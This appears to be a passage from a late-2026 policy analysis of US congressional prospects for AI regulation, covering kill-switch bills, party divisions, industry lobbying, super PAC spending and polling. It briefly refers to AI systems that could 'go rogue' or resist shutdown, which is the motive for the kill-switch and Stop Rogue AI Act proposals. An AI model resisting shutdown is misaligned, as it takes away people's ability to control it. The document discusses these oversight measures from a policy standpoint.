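The annual defense bill is a better place for rules on AI because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to AI, including that it did not repeal Section 230, but Congress overrode him by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. The override also enacted the National AI Initiative Act, which was part of the bill and required NIST to develop voluntary guidelines for managing AI's risks.

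Adam Schiff's bill on military AI would fit easily into a defense bill. It would require human control of weapons, prohibit some uses of AI in connection with nuclear weapons, and require more transparency about the Pentagon's systems, according to PYMNTS. The Pentagon might accept parts of Schiff's bill, because it told Anthropic that its policies already prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Security standards for AI developers would also fit. A license for commercial AI would be much harder to attach, because negotiators often drop measures that could endanger the whole defense bill.

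### What Democratic leaders have promised

House Democrats are preparing an agenda for their first 100 days that includes quick votes to reverse Medicaid cuts and restore health insurance tax credits, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). They have also promised investigations, including one into how Trump and his family have become wealthier since he returned to office.

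This work will leave House Democrats less time for AI. Tom Suozzi, a centrist Democrat from New York, told reporters that they should spend 75% of their time on affordability and 25% on accountability. Data centers' effect on electricity bills counts as affordability, and a hearing on the Hugging Face break-in would count as accountability, but a long negotiation over how to test frontier models doesn't fit either category well.

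Jeffries said in September that Congress needed "to begin to act urgently" on AI. In June, Lieu said the House Democrats' AI commission would give Jeffries a framework by the end of the year. That framework may matter more than the bills from 2026, because it is meant for a House that Democrats control. Separately, Greg Landsman of Ohio plans to combine proposals on data centers' electricity costs, water use and secrecy in one bill, Broadband Breakfast reported on December 3.

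Presidential politics could make compromise harder. Colvin described possible Democratic candidates for 2028 hurrying to show they take AI's dangers seriously, and Schiff has said AI could be the dominant issue in that election. Some Democrats might rather pass a strong bill in the House and campaign against Trump's opposition to it than share credit for a weaker law.

### Where the parties divide

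Democrats and Republicans overlap most on testing and emergency shutdowns.

| Position | Democrats and allies | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or ban the most advanced AI | Sanders, Casar, Ansari, El-Sayed | No sponsor of the Sanders–Casar bill |
| Require testing, safety plans or incident reports | Warner, Cantwell, Trahan, Jacobs, Beyer | Hawley, Rounds, Obernolte, Maloy |
| Require a way to shut models down | Lieu | Moran, Kennedy, Guthrie |
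| Set standards for tracking AI agents | Gottheimer | Lawler |
| Keep federal duties to a minimum | Few in public | Trump, Scalise |

Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee until January, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue," according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). He also partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana introduced the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to include a way for people to shut a system down, but the Senate blocked the bill in September.

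Mike Lawler of New York and Gottheimer introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, Giella reported. The bill would have NIST write standards for identifying AI agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access. Those standards could help an organization stop a single agent without shutting down the model behind it.

In the Senate, Republicans Hawley, Kennedy and Rounds have each supported some kind of mandatory safety measure. Democrats need four Republican votes to end debate and 11 to override a veto. But each of the three has asked for something different, and even if they all agreed on one bill, Democrats would be one vote short of ending debate and eight short of overriding a veto.

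Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader in this Congress, is harder to win over. In June he said he opposed preventing innovation and wanted federal law to override bad local policies. Hashim and Irwin reported that many Democrats considered the FRONTIER Act a nonstarter because of preemption, and that party leaders were annoyed with Trahan for proposing the bill without them.

Some critics on the left doubt that new laws are necessary. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested using existing laws instead and argued that AI companies might want a slowdown because they are spending so much. The companies' finances are a good reason to examine their motives, but they do not make the July break-in less serious. Existing laws also depend on enforcement by an administration that opposes most limits on the industry.

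### What the companies have supported

Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for more government oversight in September. Altman said he would follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and that his company needed the government's help with international coordination. These statements don't commit any of them to supporting a bill that is ready for a vote, so their positions on earlier bills are a better guide to what they would support.

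| Company | Rules on building advanced AI | Rules on deepfakes or children |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 | Supported the NO FAKES Act and California's law on age signals from devices |
| Anthropic | Said SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs after amendments; endorsed SB 53 in 2025 | Less involved |
| Google | Raised objections to SB 1047 | Supported the NO FAKES Act, through YouTube, and the California age-signal law |
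| Meta | Raised objections to SB 1047 | Supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the California age-signal law |
| xAI | Musk supported SB 1047 | Sued over Minnesota's ban on nudification technology |

Most of these companies have accepted rules on particular harms more readily than rules on how they build models. Anthropic is the main exception, but it seems unlikely to support a Sanders–Casar charter, because it wanted changes even to SB 1047, which did not require a license.

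Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, opposes the kill switch for a different reason. He told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet take over computers and resist shutdown, and that lawmakers should require monitoring instead.

### Campaign money

Super PACs linked to the AI industry put $79 million into races for 68 House and Senate seats this election cycle, according to figures from Tech Influence Watch that Mesa cited. That is about $1.2 million a seat. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give the money to candidates.

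The best-known, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted light rules and a single national standard. Hashim and Irwin reported that it and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, including $8.2 million (29%) to oppose Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had championed an AI safety bill.

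Bores, whom the AI industry opposed, lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. But the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Groups that favor stricter rules also spent money. In October, Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, who won his race. Another safety group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Wiener was already well known in San Francisco, so his victory is weak evidence that the money decided the race.

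Counting each side's winners would not show much either, because most of what Leading the Future spent in the month before mid-October went to races that were not close. It even spent $200,000 supporting Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Its influence may come more from the threat of spending. Colvin reported that some people in local races feared the kind of campaign Bores had faced. The group and its affiliates still had more than $20 million in October, although donors were pulling back and Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million.

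### What voters say they want

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The share was 56% among Democrats and about half among Republicans, so a Republican who voted for new rules would not be going against most of the party's voters.

On election day, NBC News asked voters how much AI and data centers had affected their choice for Congress. Nearly a quarter called the issue crucial, and another third called it major. Those voters favored Democrats by 64% to 34%. The question combined AI with data centers, so a voter angry about a data center's electricity use would count the same as one worried about losing control of AI.

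The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, said 81% of voters in its own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. Few people would say they oppose safety, so asking about a specific power and its drawbacks would better show how voters might react to a bill.

**Licenses.** In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked about 2,400 American adults whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the FDA regulates drugs, and 70% said yes. The comparison gives people a familiar example, but they can't tell from it that a company might wait a year for approval.

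Support for a pause on AI development depends on how the question is worded. In a 2023 poll, YouGov told about 20,800 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some AI development, and 69% supported one. In another poll that year, Rethink Priorities also gave people the views of experts who opposed a pause, and 51% supported one. The samples differed too, so the added arguments may not explain the whole 18-point gap.

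The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025. Of these, 64% thought developers should never build superhuman AI, or should not build it until they could prove it was safe and controllable. This result supports a conditional ban better than the permanent one in the Sanders–Casar bill, because the 64% includes people who would allow the technology if it were proven safe.

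Support for **age checks** can also fall when people consider their own privacy. In an August 2025 Ipsos poll in Britain, 69% supported the country's new online age checks, but only 38% said they would be likely to provide proof of age to use a messaging app. Americans might react similarly if they had to show a passport to keep using a chatbot.

Public support for restricting **deepfakes** depends partly on who would do it. In 2019, 77% of about 6,100 Americans told Pew they wanted limits on altered videos and images meant to mislead. In 2023, Pew asked about 5,100 people about false information online more generally, and 65% wanted technology companies to restrict it even if that limited freedom of information, while 55% wanted the government to. Both polls were taken before realistic AI video became common, and opinions may have changed since.

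### The measures ranked by their prospects

1. A right to sue over sexual deepfakes has the best chance. The Senate has already passed the DEFIANCE Act without opposition, and from January Democrats will decide whether the House votes on it. Trump signed the related criminal law. Both chambers will have to pass the bill again, but it should not need major changes.

2. Some protection for children who use chatbots is also likely. Members of both parties support it, and the administration said it would not target state child-safety laws. A duty to respond safely to suicidal users or offer parental controls has better prospects than the GUARD Act's ban on companions for all minors, which is more open to a First Amendment challenge.

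3. Incident reports and government testing are possible, especially as part of a defense bill. Trump has accepted voluntary versions of both, and several Republicans want mandatory ones. Agreement could still fail over state laws or over letting officials block a release.

4. A kill-switch law could attract Republicans too, but its two halves have different prospects. Requiring companies to be able to shut down their own models is fairly uncontroversial. Letting the homeland security secretary order a shutdown would worry the industry, and some Democrats may not want to give Trump's appointee that power. Trump himself might prefer it to an independent regulator, since his own administration would be in charge.

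5. Federal penalties for election deepfakes are unlikely before 2029. Courts have already struck down similar state rules, and politicians from both parties would worry about how their opponents might use the law. A requirement to label AI-generated political advertisements is more realistic.

6. A new AI department or agency is less likely still. It would cost money, take authority from existing committees and departments, and require Trump to sign a law creating a regulator he has said the country doesn't need.

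7. Licenses, a general pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence have the poorest prospects. Democrats themselves disagree about them, Trump opposes them and no Republican has sponsored the bill that contains all three. Mike Rogers, the Republican whom El-Sayed defeated in Michigan, did call for a slowdown in September, so the idea has some appeal outside the left. Casar's smaller bill against recursive self-improvement is the likeliest way to test that appeal in Congress.
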